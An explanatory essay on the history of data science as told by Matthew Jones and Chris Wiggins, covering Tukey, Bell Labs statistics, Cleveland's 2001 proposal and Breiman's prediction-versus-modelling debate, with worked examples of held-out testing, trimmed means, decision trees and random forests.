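# Matthew L. Jones and Chris Wiggins on how data science became a discipline

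## What Jones and Wiggins argue about data science

Data science is a loose name for work that combines statistics, programming and machine learning (fitting computer programs to examples so that they can handle new cases) to learn from data. The name came into wide use around 2010, and universities soon began to open data science departments and degree programs. The historian Matthew L. Jones and the applied mathematician Chris Wiggins have written a history of how the field developed. They trace it from a revolt against academic statistics, which the mathematician John Tukey began with a paper in 1962, to a contest between statisticians and computer scientists.

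Jones taught for many years at Columbia University and now holds a chair in history at Princeton. Bordonaro (2026) reports in *Matthew Jones Studies the History of Data, Surveillance, and AI* that Jones is working on the history of state surveillance. Wiggins is a Columbia professor who applied machine learning to genetics before The New York Times made him its chief data scientist. Evarts (2014) announced the appointment in *NY Times Taps Prof. Wiggins as Chief Data Scientist*. Wiggins held the post for more than a decade and moved to CNN in 2026, according to Columbia University's *Wiggins Takes on New Leadership and Research Roles in AI* (2026). Jones (2018) published part of the argument alone in *How We Became Instrumentalists (Again)*. The joint version is "The Science of Data," a chapter in *How Data Happened* by Wiggins and Jones (2023).

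The partnership grew out of a question Wiggins had about machine learning, which he used every day. In the High Signal podcast interview *What Lies Beyond Machine Learning and AI*, he says he could not see why it and statistics were separate fields when they did similar work, or why their researchers neither talked to each other nor published in the same journals. He began reading the history in the summer of 2012, and in the spring of 2013 he went to hear Jones lecture at Columbia on the history of machine learning. The following summer they both taught on a short programme for data journalists. In November 2015, Jones, who lived in a student residence as a faculty member, invited a group of undergraduates to dinner to talk about data with Wiggins. About half were engineers and half came from the humanities side of the university. Wiggins says in SuperDataScience's *How Data Happened* (2023)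 that the students told him and Jones to teach a class on the subject, and that the two of them thought it would never happen.

The next year, Columbia funded courses that crossed two of its schools. With that support, Jones and Wiggins ran "Data: Past, Present, and Future" from 2017 to 2023. The *Course page for 2017–2024* lists no prerequisites and either science or history credit, depending on the student. Wiggins said on the software company Alation's podcast that they had planned only a history of data science, but students pushed them towards the larger question of how data came to have so much influence over society. The book came out of the course, so data science takes up only one chapter.

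### Which subscribers will cancel, and why

The quarrels in this history stem from the difference between using data to predict something and using it to explain why it happens. A problem that Wiggins worked on at the Times involved both. In 2013 the newspaper was shifting from advertising towards subscriptions, and it wanted to know which subscribers were about to cancel and why.

Suppose a newspaper has last year's records for 100,000 subscribers: what each one paid, how often each one visited the site, and whether each one cancelled. Somebody trained in mathematical statistics, the academic field that studies methods of inference by definition, theorem and proof, would probably begin with an assumption about how cancellations arise. If p is the probability that a subscriber cancels, the assumption might be

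log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × price + c × visits.

The statistician estimates the unknown numbers a, b and c from the records. The estimate of b measures how strongly cancellation is associated with price among people who visit equally often. If the equation is right, the statistician can use theorems to calculate how far that estimate is likely to be from the true value. This is inference, which means using data to learn how the process that produced them works.

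The subscriptions manager may only want a list of subscribers likely to cancel. Making that list is prediction, which means using data to guess outcomes not yet seen, whatever the process behind them. Any procedure will do if it picks the right names. To test one, the analyst fits it to 80,000 of the records and keeps back the other 20,000, the held-out data. If one subscriber in twenty cancels, 1,000 names drawn at random from the held-out data will include about 50 who left. If one procedure picks 1,000 names that include 300 who left, and another picks 1,000 that include 400, the second is better, and the analyst can tell this without explaining why anyone cancelled. The test uses held-out data because a flexible enough procedure could memorise the 80,000 outcomes it was fitted to, score perfectly on them, and be useless on anybody new.

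Wiggins says he likes this style of work because the tools can handle data with a great many measurements per person and because the analyst can see when a method has failed. Jones centres his article on the preference for prediction. He writes that researchers in many of the fields that fed into data science long valued prediction above knowledge of an interpretable or causal model.

A newspaper can predict well which subscribers will cancel and still not know how to keep them. People who phone to complain may be more likely to cancel, so complaints help predict cancellation, but disconnecting the phone would not keep anyone subscribed. The equation doesn't settle the matter either, because readers who pay different prices may also differ in ways the records miss. Wiggins calls this a painful lesson. In High Signal, he compares a firm that only predicts to a hospital that forecasts which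 patients will recover but never gives anyone medicine. The firm needs to know which treatment works, and the surest way to learn that is to run an experiment, such as offering a discount to a random half of the subscribers at risk and counting the cancellations in each half.

### A fight over a word

Wiggins and Jones describe two uses of the term "data science". In industry, it came to mean machine learning and statistics together with the engineering needed to build digital products. In universities, it covers a wider and less technical set of skills, from cleaning up messy files to explaining results. Wiggins and Jones decline to say which usage is correct, and propose instead to "outline contours of contestation around the term".

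For a decade, practitioners had argued over how data science differs from statistics, from machine learning, or from the "data mining" of the 1990s, which searched very large databases for useful patterns. According to Jones and Wiggins, these arguments are fundamentally about who has authority in dealing with data and who gains the capacity to rearrange power. They are also about who gets funding from companies, universities or government. This does not mean that the methods are empty or equally good.

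Wiggins says in SuperDataScience that he took the phrase "rearrange power" from the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway, who told his colleagues after the Snowden disclosures of 2013 that cryptography is political because it changes who can do what. Politics in this sense concerns power and has nothing to do with voting. For example, a newspaper that can rank its readers by how likely they are to leave can quietly offer a lower price to only some of them, and the readers cannot do anything comparable in return.

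In *data science*, a set of slides from 2016, Wiggins divides the field's history into two periods. The first is a "slow burn" at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research laboratory, where data science was a kind of "heretical statistics". This period includes the work of Tukey and of later dissenters such as William Cleveland and Leo Breiman. The second begins in 2009, when data science "caught fire" as a job description. The two periods involve different people and motives, and the second is much shorter.

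### The job title

Jeff Hammerbacher joined Facebook as a research scientist in April 2006, a year out of Harvard. His first task, according to BusinessWeek's *This Tech Bubble Is Different* (2011), was to find out why the site succeeded at some universities and failed at others. The company had no tools for such questions, so he built a team to make them. DJ Patil was running a similar group at LinkedIn. The two met in 2008 to compare notes, and in *Building data science teams*, Patil (2015) describes that meeting as in many ways the start of data science as a distinct profession.

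Patil has also told a humbler story. Quartz's *The origins of the job title "data scientist"* recounts that LinkedIn's human-resources department wanted fewer kinds of analyst on its organisation chart, so Patil asked a friend at Facebook what to call them all. The friend suggested "data scientist". Nobody meant to found a field, Patil told the writer Michael Lewis; they were "just trying to get HR off our backs". Applications rose sharply once LinkedIn changed the title. Neither man was the first to use the phrase "data science". Wiggins pointed out to Shea (2022), in *What Is the State of Data Science Today?*, that Cleveland had proposed a field of that name in 2001.

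Hammerbacher (2009) gave a more substantial reason for the new title in *Information Platforms and the Rise of the Data Scientist*. He explained that the existing titles did not fit because one member of his team might, in a single day, write a data-processing program, design a hypothesis test and run a regression (fit an equation relating one quantity to others). Wiggins likes to draw attention to the last duty on Hammerbacher's list, explaining the results clearly to the rest of the company.

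Employers soon wanted all of these skills in one person, and the data scientist Joel Grus made fun of them for it. His list, which Wiggins and Jones reprint, parodies a passage by the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein on what a competent human being should be able to do. Grus's data scientist can run a regression, scrape a website, talk to a businessperson, pretend to understand deep learning and "hack a p-value", which means trying different analyses until a result passes the usual test of statistical significance. The list ends with "Specialization is for engineers". No university department taught this combination of skills, so none could easily claim the job as its own. Patil told Science Friday, in *10 Questions for the Nation's First Chief Data Scientist*, that the main thing about the job description is that it is amorphous.

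By 2011 Hammerbacher had left Facebook and become disillusioned with the purpose of the work. He told BusinessWeek that the best minds of his generation were "thinking about how to make people click ads", and added, "That sucks." The line echoes the opening of Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, and Wiggins and Jones begin their discussion of data science by placing the two side by side. Explaining the choice to Hendrix (2023) in *A History of Data from the Age of Reason*, Jones said he hears in Hammerbacher's remark a gap between how much the new techniques could do and how narrowly companies used them. Hammerbacher's own remedy was to co-found Cloudera, which sold similar tools to other businesses and to scientists, who might use them to find a gene that a group of cancer patients had in common.

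Wiggins and Jones think the excitement was partly justified. Recommendation systems let shops make money from the "long tail", the huge number of items that each sell only a few copies. Speech recognition improved until people could talk to their telephones. The Medallion Fund, which they call the most profitable fund in finance, trades on statistical analysis backed by careful software engineering. Sequencing whole genomes in the 1990s turned biology from a science with little data into one with a great deal, as the biologist Shirley Tilghman wrote in *Nature* in 2000.

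These examples show that learning from data was worth paying for. They show less about data science as a field, because Medallion and the genome projects were under way long before people at LinkedIn began using the title "data scientist", and the people involved called themselves mathematicians, physicists and biologists. That fits the thesis quite well, because if the successes came before the name, people had good reason to argue about which field deserved the credit.

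### Does the history have a subject?

Jones and Wiggins benefit from refusing to define data science, because any definition favours somebody. If data science is learning from data, statisticians have been doing it all along and have a strong claim on the money, but if it is building products out of data, engineers have the better claim. In *50 Years of Data Science*, the Stanford statistician David Donoho bases his definition on learning from data and attributes the field's present scope to commercial motives. A historian who started from his definition, or from an engineer's, would have taken a side.

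The refusal also helps explain episodes like one that Wiggins recounts in High Signal. At some point Facebook relabelled its data analysts as data scientists, and the existing data science team then renamed itself Core Data Science. The title had become worth having, and those who already held it moved to protect it. A history of the contest over the name can record this, but a history organised around a fixed set of tasks has trouble explaining it, since the tasks had not changed.

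Wiggins and Jones decline to draw a sharp boundary around data science, but they still need a rough one to decide who belongs in its history. Tukey's 1962 paper was about "data analysis", and he was not taking sides in a quarrel over the words "data science". To make him an ancestor of Facebook's analysts, Wiggins and Jones need some idea of what he and they had in common. Their idea is roughly the practical handling of messy data for some use outside mathematics, which is common to both of the usages they describe. Jones, writing alone, had less need for such an idea because his subject is a culture of prediction that judged models by how well they worked, and one can check whether a given researcher belonged to it. The drawback is that he says little about job titles in the article.

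In *How Everything Became Data*, Ben Tarnoff (2023) praises Jones and Wiggins's handling of difficult concepts but finds their book episodic, with too few threads between chapters and too loose a link between the history of statistics and the history of computing. He blames the lecture course in which most chapters began. He does not mention the missing definition, but stating the subject at the outset might have helped connect the chapters.

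Wiggins answers such worries by pointing out that the meanings of neighbouring terms are no more stable. "Statistics" entered English from German in 1770 and meant the study of states and what made them great. It had nothing to do with mathematics and did not require numbers. When some writers in the early nineteenth century began drawing up tables, with a row for each country and columns for population or troops, the self-described high statisticians dismissed their work as vulgar statistics. The table-makers won so completely that "statistics" is now a synonym for numbers. The meaning of "artificial intelligence" has changed faster, and was different in the 1960s, the 1990s and 2020. Wiggins adds that data science also has no old buildings with its name carved over the door.

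This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a word must have a fixed meaning before it can have a history, but it does not fully answer the worry about Tukey. A historian of statistics also has to decide whether to trace the word back to students of statecraft or the practice back to astronomers and gamblers who never used the word. Wiggins and Jones follow the word in some places and the practice in others, and readers have to watch for the change.

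The word "fundamentally" also needs testing. The evidence for funding and prestige is strong. Applications at LinkedIn rose when the job title changed. *The 2010s*, a chapter of an online history of the field, describes neighbouring university disciplines attaching themselves to a subject that brought in students and gifts. Jones and Wiggins's own course fits the pattern too. According to Columbia Entrepreneurship's *Collaboratory@Columbia to Embed Data Literacy Throughout Curriculum*, it was among the first to come out of a programme that Columbia's Data Science Institute had helped to found. Power is a weaker part of the case, if only because the concept is so broad. Wiggins grants that many capabilities rearrange power in Rogaway's sense, and something true of most technologies cannot explain why people fought so hard over this name.

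Some of the disagreement seems to be over what people want from data rather than over money or position. When Wiggins was predicting which genes would become more or less active, the experimental biologists he worked with told him that this was nice, but that they really wanted to know which experiment to do next. As Wiggins tells it, no one's grant or job title was at stake. The biologists wanted something different from the data, and would have wanted it however the university had divided its money.

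## Tukey, Bell Labs and Cleveland: the case for a wider statistics

During the Second World War, statisticians worked on military problems, such as how many shells from a batch an inspector must test before passing the rest. According to Jones, Mina Rees, who ran mathematics funding at the US Office of Naval Research, and the statistician Harold Hotelling helped turn the success of this applied work into money and prestige for theoretical, mathematical statistics rather than the practical kind that had earned them. Bradley Efron, later a professor at Stanford, recalls that when he was a student, the influence of Jerzy Neyman and Abraham Wald was near its height in American departments. Both men had recast statistics as a search for procedures that are provably the best under stated assumptions.

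Tukey drew a different lesson from the war. In an interview that Jones quotes, he said that war problems made it natural to see statistics as something people would use on data. He thought others with practical experience must have felt the same but had "failed to advertise it".

Jones's explanation for the turn to theory is more convincing about prestige inside universities than about funding in general. Money can't fully explain the turn, because the US Army helped pay for Tukey's 1962 attack on mathematical statistics through a contract with Princeton, and Jones himself finds that military and intelligence agencies supported much of the practical work done outside statistics departments.

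### Tukey's new science

In *The Future of Data Analysis*, a 67-page paper in *The Annals of Mathematical Statistics*, a journal of theorems and proofs, Tukey (1962) explained why he no longer felt at home in statistics. He wrote that he had long thought he was a statistician, but that his real interest was data analysis. By this he meant procedures for analysing data, ways of interpreting the results, the planning of data collection, and whatever parts of mathematical statistics help with any of these. He saw inference from a sample to a population as a large part of data analysis, but not all of it.

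Tukey then asked what sort of subject data analysis was. He thought most people would require a science to have intellectual content, to be organised into an understandable form, and to rely on experience as the final test of validity. Mathematics fails the last requirement, because a theorem is valid if it follows from its axioms, and no measurement can overturn it. Data analysis meets all three. It relies on experience because a method that keeps giving wrong answers about real data is a bad method, however elegant the proof behind it. Tukey concluded that data analysis is a science, though an unusual one, since it is defined by a problem that turns up everywhere rather than by a subject matter such as stars or living things. He thought statisticians had to decide whether their final standard was data or proof. They could switch between the two but not hold both at once, and he expected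 work that served neither to "sink out of sight".

Tukey drew three principles from this. Data analysts should seek scope and usefulness rather than security. They should be willing to err moderately often so that inadequate evidence more often suggests the right answer. They should use mathematics as a basis for judgment, not as proof or a stamp of validity.

Tukey put usefulness before security. He wanted statisticians to recommend a method as soon as they had reasonable grounds to think it sound, and to accept that some of their advice would be wrong. A critic had told him privately not to publish a new test of his until he could give its power function, which shows how likely a test is to detect effects of different sizes. Tukey replied with the example of Student's t, a familiar test that this standard would have ruled out. Researchers began using it before anyone had established its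 distribution even for ideal data, and nobody has ever been able to guarantee its error rate on real data.

He also objected to his colleagues' preoccupation with optimal methods, and the ordinary average shows why. If measurements follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the average is the best estimate of the centre. But Paul Olmstead, who had long experience of engineering data, reckoned that about a tenth of such measurements are "wild shots". Suppose the good measurements have a standard deviation of 1 and the wild ones a standard deviation of 3. The variance of the mixture is then

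0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 3² = 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8,

so the wild tenth adds as much variance as all the rest. One remedy is to take eleven measurements, drop the two highest and the two lowest, and average the other seven. On perfect bell-curve data with a standard deviation of 1, this trimmed mean has a variance of 0.102, against 0.091 for the ordinary average, so the analyst pays about 12% for the insurance. On data from the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values far more often, the ordinary average has infinite variance and the trimmed mean does not. Tukey compared teaching a single procedure for every sample to teaching doctors that the only pill to give is aspirin.

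Donoho says Tukey's 1962 paper lists four influences on data analysis: the formal theories of statistics, rapid developments in computers and display devices, ever larger bodies of data in many fields, and a growing emphasis on quantification across the disciplines. He finds the list surprisingly modern, and notes that statisticians would have been shocked to see their theory as just one of four items. Yet Tukey was rather cool about computers in the paper, and his quarrel with mathematical statistics would have made sense without them. He judged them "important but not vital" in many instances, and reported that he could carry out one of his new procedures on 36 values with pen, paper and a slide rule.

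### Fourteen numbers

Mathematical statisticians had concentrated on what Tukey came to call confirmatory work, which tests a hypothesis the researcher already has. He wanted as much respect for exploratory work, which looks for hypotheses worth testing. One of his examples uses fourteen numbers:

−341, −161, −104, −97, −59, 14, 22, 45, 54, 93, 137, 193, 454, 473

The top two look odd, but every sample has a largest value. Tukey's procedure takes the distance of each high or low value from the median, 34, and divides it by the distance one would expect at that rank in fourteen draws from a standard bell curve. If all the numbers came from one bell curve, the answers should be roughly equal. Here the typical answer is 174. For 454, the second largest, it is

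(454 − 34) / 1.194 = 352,

about twice the typical figure. Tukey therefore picks out 454 for special attention, along with 473 because it is more extreme still.

The analyst doesn't yet know why the two readings are high. Suppose seven machines took two readings each, and both high readings came from the same machine. This is a good clue, but it is poor evidence that the machine is the cause. The chance that the top two readings share a machine by luck is only 1 in 13, but an analyst who is exploring will also look at the operator, the shift and the supplier. With ten unrelated ways of pairing up the readings, the chance of at least one such coincidence is 1 − (12/13)¹⁰, or about 55%. Confirmatory work starts when the analyst names the suspect machine in advance and takes fourteen new readings. Fourteen readings make 91 possible pairs, so if nothing is wrong with that machine, the chance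 that its two readings are the highest is 1 in 91.

Tukey advised analysts in a new area to ask first what the data suggest and later what they establish. He still considered confirmation necessary, and in a 1980 article, *We Need Both Exploratory and Confirmatory*, he insisted on teaching both. In 1968 he had written that analysts can safely appraise a procedure only on different data from those used to determine it, which is the reasoning behind held-out data.

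Exploratory work also relies on assumptions. A post on Columbia University's statistics blog, *exploratory data analysis and confirmatory data analysis are the same thing* (2025), describes Tukey's methods as "ultimately model-based". Among the fourteen numbers, for example, 454 looks odd only by comparison with a bell curve.

### Why Bell Labs

Tukey worked at both Princeton and Bell Labs. Donoho writes that academic statistics as a whole did not follow Tukey, but that his Bell Labs colleagues, who were not in statistics departments, found it easier to follow him.

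John Chambers, one of those colleagues, gives three examples of the work that made the difference in *Greater or lesser statistics* (1993). In each, a statistician who waited for a theorem about the data would have had nothing to offer the company. Businesses produced huge quantities of billing and inventory records, which nobody had designed for research and companies usually soon threw away. Telephone and computer networks could generate several megabytes of data an hour, and to make sense of them a statistician had to consider the network's layout and the flow of messages through it, which traditional models left out. Makers of computer components ran extensive tests, but engineers had usually calculated a few quality scores and discarded everything else.

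Chambers adds that people at Bell Labs appreciated this research, although relatively little of it fitted the tradition of university statistics that academics had to worry about. Tukey once suggested at a meeting that statisticians might look at how people actually analyse data. A "very eminent and senior statistician" replied that the idea might have merit, but that young statisticians should not indulge in it too much, since it might distort their ideas.

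Tukey and Chambers were not neutral observers, and Princeton does not fit a sharp contrast between Bell Labs and the universities. A Princeton research group was working on trimmed means when Tukey wrote his paper, and Donoho later helped develop data-analysis software for Princeton's statistics department, so a university could evidently do this kind of work if it chose to.

The most influential product of Bell Labs statistics was S, a language for describing calculations on data and drawing graphs, which Chambers and Rick Becker began to develop in the mid-1970s. Robert Gentleman and Ross Ihaka wrote a free equivalent, R, in the 1990s, and it became the standard language of academic statistics. An R user with eleven measurements stored as x can type mean(x) to get the ordinary average, or mean(x, trim = 0.2) to get Tukey's trimmed mean. Anyone who has the data and the full list of commands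 can switch between the two, rerun the analysis and see whether the conclusion changes.

Donoho believes code did more than exhortation to win people over. Many statisticians had not seen why data analysis mattered, because the phrase was vague until they could download somebody's analysis, run it and measure whether a change improved it. After that, he thinks, it was obvious that data analysis could be studied as a science. This is plausible, though many R users never think about Tukey's argument.

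Computers also changed the theory. Jones quotes Efron telling his fellow statisticians in 1979 that the computer "has redefined 'simple' in the mathematical sciences". Simple had meant easy to derive and work out by hand. The uncertainty of an average is simple in this sense, because one divides the standard deviation by the square root of the sample size. The median has no such formula. Efron's bootstrap, published the same year, estimates its uncertainty by repeated sampling. To apply it to Tukey's data, a computer draws fourteen values at random from the original fourteen, allowing repeats, and records their median. It does this 1,000 times, and the spread of the 1,000 medians indicates how uncertain the original median is. This would be tedious by hand but takes only a few lines of code. The bootstrap also does not assume that the data follow a bell curve, and Diaconis and Efron (1983)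 counted this among the main benefits of computer-intensive methods.

### Cleveland's budget

By 1993 Chambers thought statisticians had to choose between "lesser statistics", the methodology in the profession's textbooks, journals and doctoral dissertations, and "greater statistics", which was everything to do with learning from data, from the first planning to the final report. His main worry was the neglect of data preparation, which often takes most of the human effort in a large project. Database software could already reject impossible values, such as a negative age. A statistician would also want it to flag values that are possible but surprising, such as a telephone bill ten times the previous month's. Chambers predicted that if statisticians stayed aloof, other people would do this work and do it less well. He wanted departments to count software as research, reward the people who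 wrote it, and bring students into projects with other disciplines.

William Cleveland, also at Bell Labs, responded to such complaints with a plan and budget for a university department. His six-page paper, *Data Science* (Cleveland, 2001), divided the work of the enlarged field into six areas and proposed "data science" as its name.

| Area | Share | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Multidisciplinary investigations | 25% | Analysing data with researchers in other subjects |
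| Models and methods | 20% | Building statistical models and estimating their unknown quantities |
| Computing with data | 15% | Hardware, software and algorithms |
| Pedagogy | 15% | How to teach the subject, from elementary school to corporate training |
| Tool evaluation | 5% | Surveys of what analysts use and need, and studies of how people develop tools |
| Theory | 20% | Foundations, both mathematical and non-mathematical |

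The shares apply to the resources a department has left after teaching its courses, and are also a rough guide to the mix of courses. Cleveland judges work in all six areas by how much it helps a data analyst learn from data. A new tool helps directly, and a theory can help indirectly as a basis for building tools. Theory therefore keeps a fifth of the budget, but theorists must be able to say how their work will eventually benefit the analyst. Every student would study probability intensively, while only a few would need measure theory, its abstract mathematical foundation.

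Cleveland justified the largest share by pointing out that the greatest advances in statistics had come from people close to data, such as R. A. Fisher, who invented the design of experiments while working on agriculture. Cleveland gave no calculation for the exact percentages, and a department could accept his test but divide the money differently.

Few departments seem to have tried. Donoho says that several he knew well in 2001 could have fitted all their activity into the 20% for theory, and that some still could when he was writing in 2017. He could not think of one that spent 15% on computing or 15% on pedagogy. These are one professor's recollections, not a survey. *Cleveland’s (?) 2001 plan for redefining statistics as “data science”* (2012), a post on the biostatisticians' blog Simply Statistics, suggests that many biostatistics departments already followed Cleveland's proportions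 pretty closely. Both accounts could be right, because biostatisticians usually work alongside medical researchers who bring them data and want answers, which makes their position more like Bell Labs' than a mathematics department's.

Cleveland's plan had little to do with the rise of the job title "data scientist". FlowingData's *An action plan for data science, a decade ago* (2012) called his paper "rarely-cited", and Simply Statistics expressed uncertainty about its origin. By then Facebook and LinkedIn had employed data scientists for several years.

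### A larger statistics or a new field?

Cleveland, Chambers and Efron all wanted to enlarge their own field, statistics. Cleveland put "expanding" the field in his subtitle. If Tukey was doing the same, calling him the founder of a different field is misleading. Peter Huber, a statistician whom Donoho quotes, held that Tukey "redefined our subject" and broadened the term "data analysis" to cover all of statistics. Dempster, in *John W. Tukey as "philosopher"*, likewise calls exploratory data analysis a subfield of statistics.

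This objection is right about most of the reformers but only half right about Tukey. His 1962 definition includes mathematical statistics in data analysis only where it applies to data. He also wanted experience to replace proof as the final standard, which is a much bigger change than adding topics to a syllabus. But he expected the parts of statistics held to this standard to belong to the new science, and he urged statisticians to contribute more to it. In *Data analysis, computation and mathematics*, Tukey (1972) gave a practical reason for preferring the name "data analysis" to "statistics": it left people free to use probability where they needed it and avoid it elsewhere. He seems to have cared less about whose field it was than about what its members would accept as a good answer.

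Jones's article does not depend much on the distinction. He argues that the data sciences drew on subfields of applied statistics, among other sources, and that the people in those subfields broke with the values, training and publishing habits of academic statistics. They could do so without leaving the discipline. Wiggins's phrase "heretical statistics" also fits people who started out inside the discipline.

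Tukey is harder to fit into a history of prediction. He distrusted models, and quoted his colleague Martin Wilk's remark that good science "uses models and 'theory' but never believes them", which is close to instrumentalism, the view that a model should be judged by how well it works. But prediction is not among his three principles, and he expected a competent statistician to study the output, follow up the clues and exercise judgment. A program that ranks subscribers by their risk of cancelling, without showing why they might cancel, would have met few of those expectations. Jones allows for this by treating exploratory data analysis and pattern recognition, the work of training machines to classify things such as tanks in photographs, as separate strands. The preference for prediction over explanation owes more to pattern recognition, and to Leo Breiman and Vladimir Vapnik, than to Tukey.

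## Breiman's two cultures and the case for prediction

Leo Breiman was a tenured probability theorist at UCLA when he "got tired of doing theory" and resigned. As Cutler (2010) recalls in *Remembering Leo Breiman*, Breiman then worked as a consultant for thirteen years, with no formal training in statistics, before joining Berkeley's statistics department in 1980. Shortly before he joined, he described a new prediction method to a prominent statistician there, who first asked, "What's the model for the data?"

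Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, argued that this habit of mind was holding statistics back. He pictured nature as a box that takes in inputs x, such as a patient's age and blood tests, and produces an outcome y, such as survival. Members of what he called the data-modelling culture assume that the box contains a particular random process, such as a linear equation plus noise. They estimate the unknown numbers in this data model and draw their conclusions from it. Members of the algorithmic culture treat the inside of the box as unknown. They look for an algorithmic model, meaning any procedure that turns x into a good guess at y, and judge it by its accuracy on held-out data. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture and 2% to the second.

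Breiman charged the majority of statisticians with producing irrelevant theory and doubtful conclusions. Every article he read in the *Annals of Statistics* began by assuming a model and then derived mathematics from it. He pointed out that in applied work, conclusions from a fitted model describe the model's mechanism, and they may be wrong about nature if nature's mechanism is different. One well-known statistician had fitted a linear equation to faculty salaries, using gender and measures of academic performance. The coefficient for gender was statistically significant, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination. Breiman objected that nobody had asked whether a linear equation could have produced the salaries, though he did not say that the conclusion was false.

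Checking whether a model fits the data is harder than it sounds. Breiman once simulated data with seven input variables and a curved relationship, and the standard tests did not reject a straight-line model until the curvature was extreme. Cleveland, who had helped develop the practice of inspecting a model's errors for signs of a bad fit, admitted at a Berkeley seminar in 1993 that it failed beyond four or five dimensions. Several incompatible models can therefore pass these checks. An analyst can choose five variables out of 30 in 142,506 ways, and many of the resulting equations may fit almost equally well but imply that different variables matter. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses tell conflicting stories about one crime.

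Algorithmic models have the same problem. When Breiman trained a small neural network (a web of simple adjustable units) 100 times on the same data, he found 32 different solutions with about equal error. His remedy was to combine many models instead of choosing one.

### Trees and forests

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose a newspaper has these records:

| Subscriber | Visits a month | Monthly price | Outcome |
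|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $20 | Cancelled |
| B | 2 | $10 | Stayed |
| C | 3 | $20 | Cancelled |
| D | 4 | $25 | Cancelled |
| E | 8 | $10 | Stayed |
| F | 12 | $20 | Stayed |
| G | 15 | $25 | Stayed |
| H | 20 | $10 | Stayed |

A program tries every question about a single variable and keeps the one that best separates the outcomes. Guessing that everybody stays gives three mistakes. Asking who pays more than $15 reduces them to two, F and G. Asking who visits fewer than six times, halfway between D's four visits and E's eight, leaves one mistake, B, so the program starts with that question. Among the four infrequent visitors, the price question then separates B from the rest. The finished tree predicts that people cancel if they visit fewer than six times and pay more than $15.

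Anyone can read a decision tree. Breiman once showed Colorado judges one that predicted delays in criminal cases. One of its branches was for a slow district, and he overheard a judge say, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet."

Trees are also unstable. This tree predicts that a new subscriber who makes seven visits and pays $25 will stay. Without E's record, the cut would have fallen at eight visits, halfway between D and F, and the tree would have predicted a cancellation.

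Breiman's method of bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating", takes advantage of this instability. The program draws eight records at random from the eight, allowing repeats, as in Efron's bootstrap, and grows a tree on them. It does this many times and lets the trees vote. Three draws might give:

- A, B, C, D, D, F, G, H: the cut is at eight visits, so the new subscriber cancels.
- A, B, C, D, E, F, F, G: the cut is at six, so the new subscriber stays.
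- A, A, B, C, D, F, G, G: the cut is at eight, so the new subscriber cancels.

The vote is two to one for cancelling. To see why voting helps, suppose each tree is wrong 30% of the time and the trees make their mistakes independently. The chance that at least two of three are wrong is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216,

and with 25 trees the chance of a wrong majority is below 2%. Real trees grow on overlapping data and share many mistakes, so the gain is smaller. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, related a forest's error to the strength of its individual trees and the correlation between them. A random forest reduces the correlation by letting the program consider only a few randomly chosen variables at each question, by default about the square root of the total number.

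Breiman reported an error rate of 12.4% for a single tree and 3.4% for a forest on a test of recognising printed letters. On diabetes data, the error rate fell only from 25.3% to 24.2%. Forests are also harder to interpret, because nobody can follow the votes of 100 trees. Breiman gave single trees a B for prediction and an A+ for interpretability, and forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

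Breiman denied that this made forests uninformative, and to show why, he used records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died. Each record had 19 variables. He compared a forest with logistic regression, the type of equation a statistician might use for cancelled subscriptions, and repeatedly held back a tenth of the patients to measure the errors.

| Method | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Predict that everyone survives | 20.6% |
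| Logistic regression, all 19 variables | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression, variables 7 and 11 | 22.9% |
| Logistic regression, variable 12 | 15.7% |
| Random forest, variable 12 | 14.3% |
| Random forest, all 19 variables | 12.3% |

Judging by the coefficients of the full logistic regression, variables 7 and 11 mattered most, yet an equation using only those two did worse than predicting that everyone survives. To find the important variables with a forest, Breiman shuffled each variable's values among patients left out of a tree's sample and measured how much the errors increased. He found that variables 12 and 17 were important, and that they were so closely related that either could replace the other.

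The example is good evidence that a readable equation can mislead people about which variables matter, but weaker evidence against data models in general. With all 19 variables, logistic regression misclassified about eight more of the 155 patients than the random forest did. With variable 12 alone, it did better than with all 19, and misclassified only about two more patients than a forest using the same variable. Much of its disadvantage seems to have come from fitting too many variables to too few patients.

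### From tanks and smog to Bell Labs

Jones traces the algorithmic culture to work done long before Breiman named it. In the early 1960s, engineers at Philco, then a division of Ford, worked under a US Army contract on the automatic recognition of features in photographs. Other pattern recognition researchers, in company laboratories and universities, typically had military support too. By the late 1960s, Jones writes, most of them cared little whether neural networks resembled the brain, as long as the networks classified things correctly. Alvarado (2024) reports in *Data Science from 1963 to 2012* that the US Air Force set up a Data Sciences Laboratory in 1963, and that pattern recognition and neural networks were a significant part of its research.

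Vladimir Vapnik developed a similar approach at the Institute for Control Science in the Soviet Union in the 1960s and 1970s. Jones quotes his later account, in which Vapnik called this approach instrumentalist and the older one realist. A realist tries to find a law of nature by understanding how the data arose, while an instrumentalist looks only for the function that fits the data best. Vapnik said the realist approach had failed on high-dimensional data, which have many measurements for each person or thing.

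In the 1990s Vapnik worked at Bell Labs with Isabelle Guyon, a French neural-network researcher, and others on the support vector machine. This method separates two classes with a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. If no flat boundary separates the classes, the analyst adds variables computed from the existing ones. Suppose patients with readings of −3 and 3 are ill, and those with −1 and 1 are well. No single cutoff on the reading separates the two groups, but the squared reading is 9 for the ill patients and 1 for the well ones, so a cutoff of 5 on the square separates them. The method succeeded by increasing the number of variables, which statisticians had usually tried to reduce.

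Breiman came to the same preference through consulting. For the Environmental Protection Agency, he tried to forecast Los Angeles smog from more than 450 weather variables. He fitted equations to five years of data, tested them on the next two, and got too many false alarms. In another job, he had to identify ships from the peaks in their radar profiles. The number of peaks changed with the angle of the ship, so the data did not fit the usual methods, and he eventually thought of the classification tree. He later used a tree with 1,500 possible questions to detect chlorine in chemical compounds, with about 95% accuracy.

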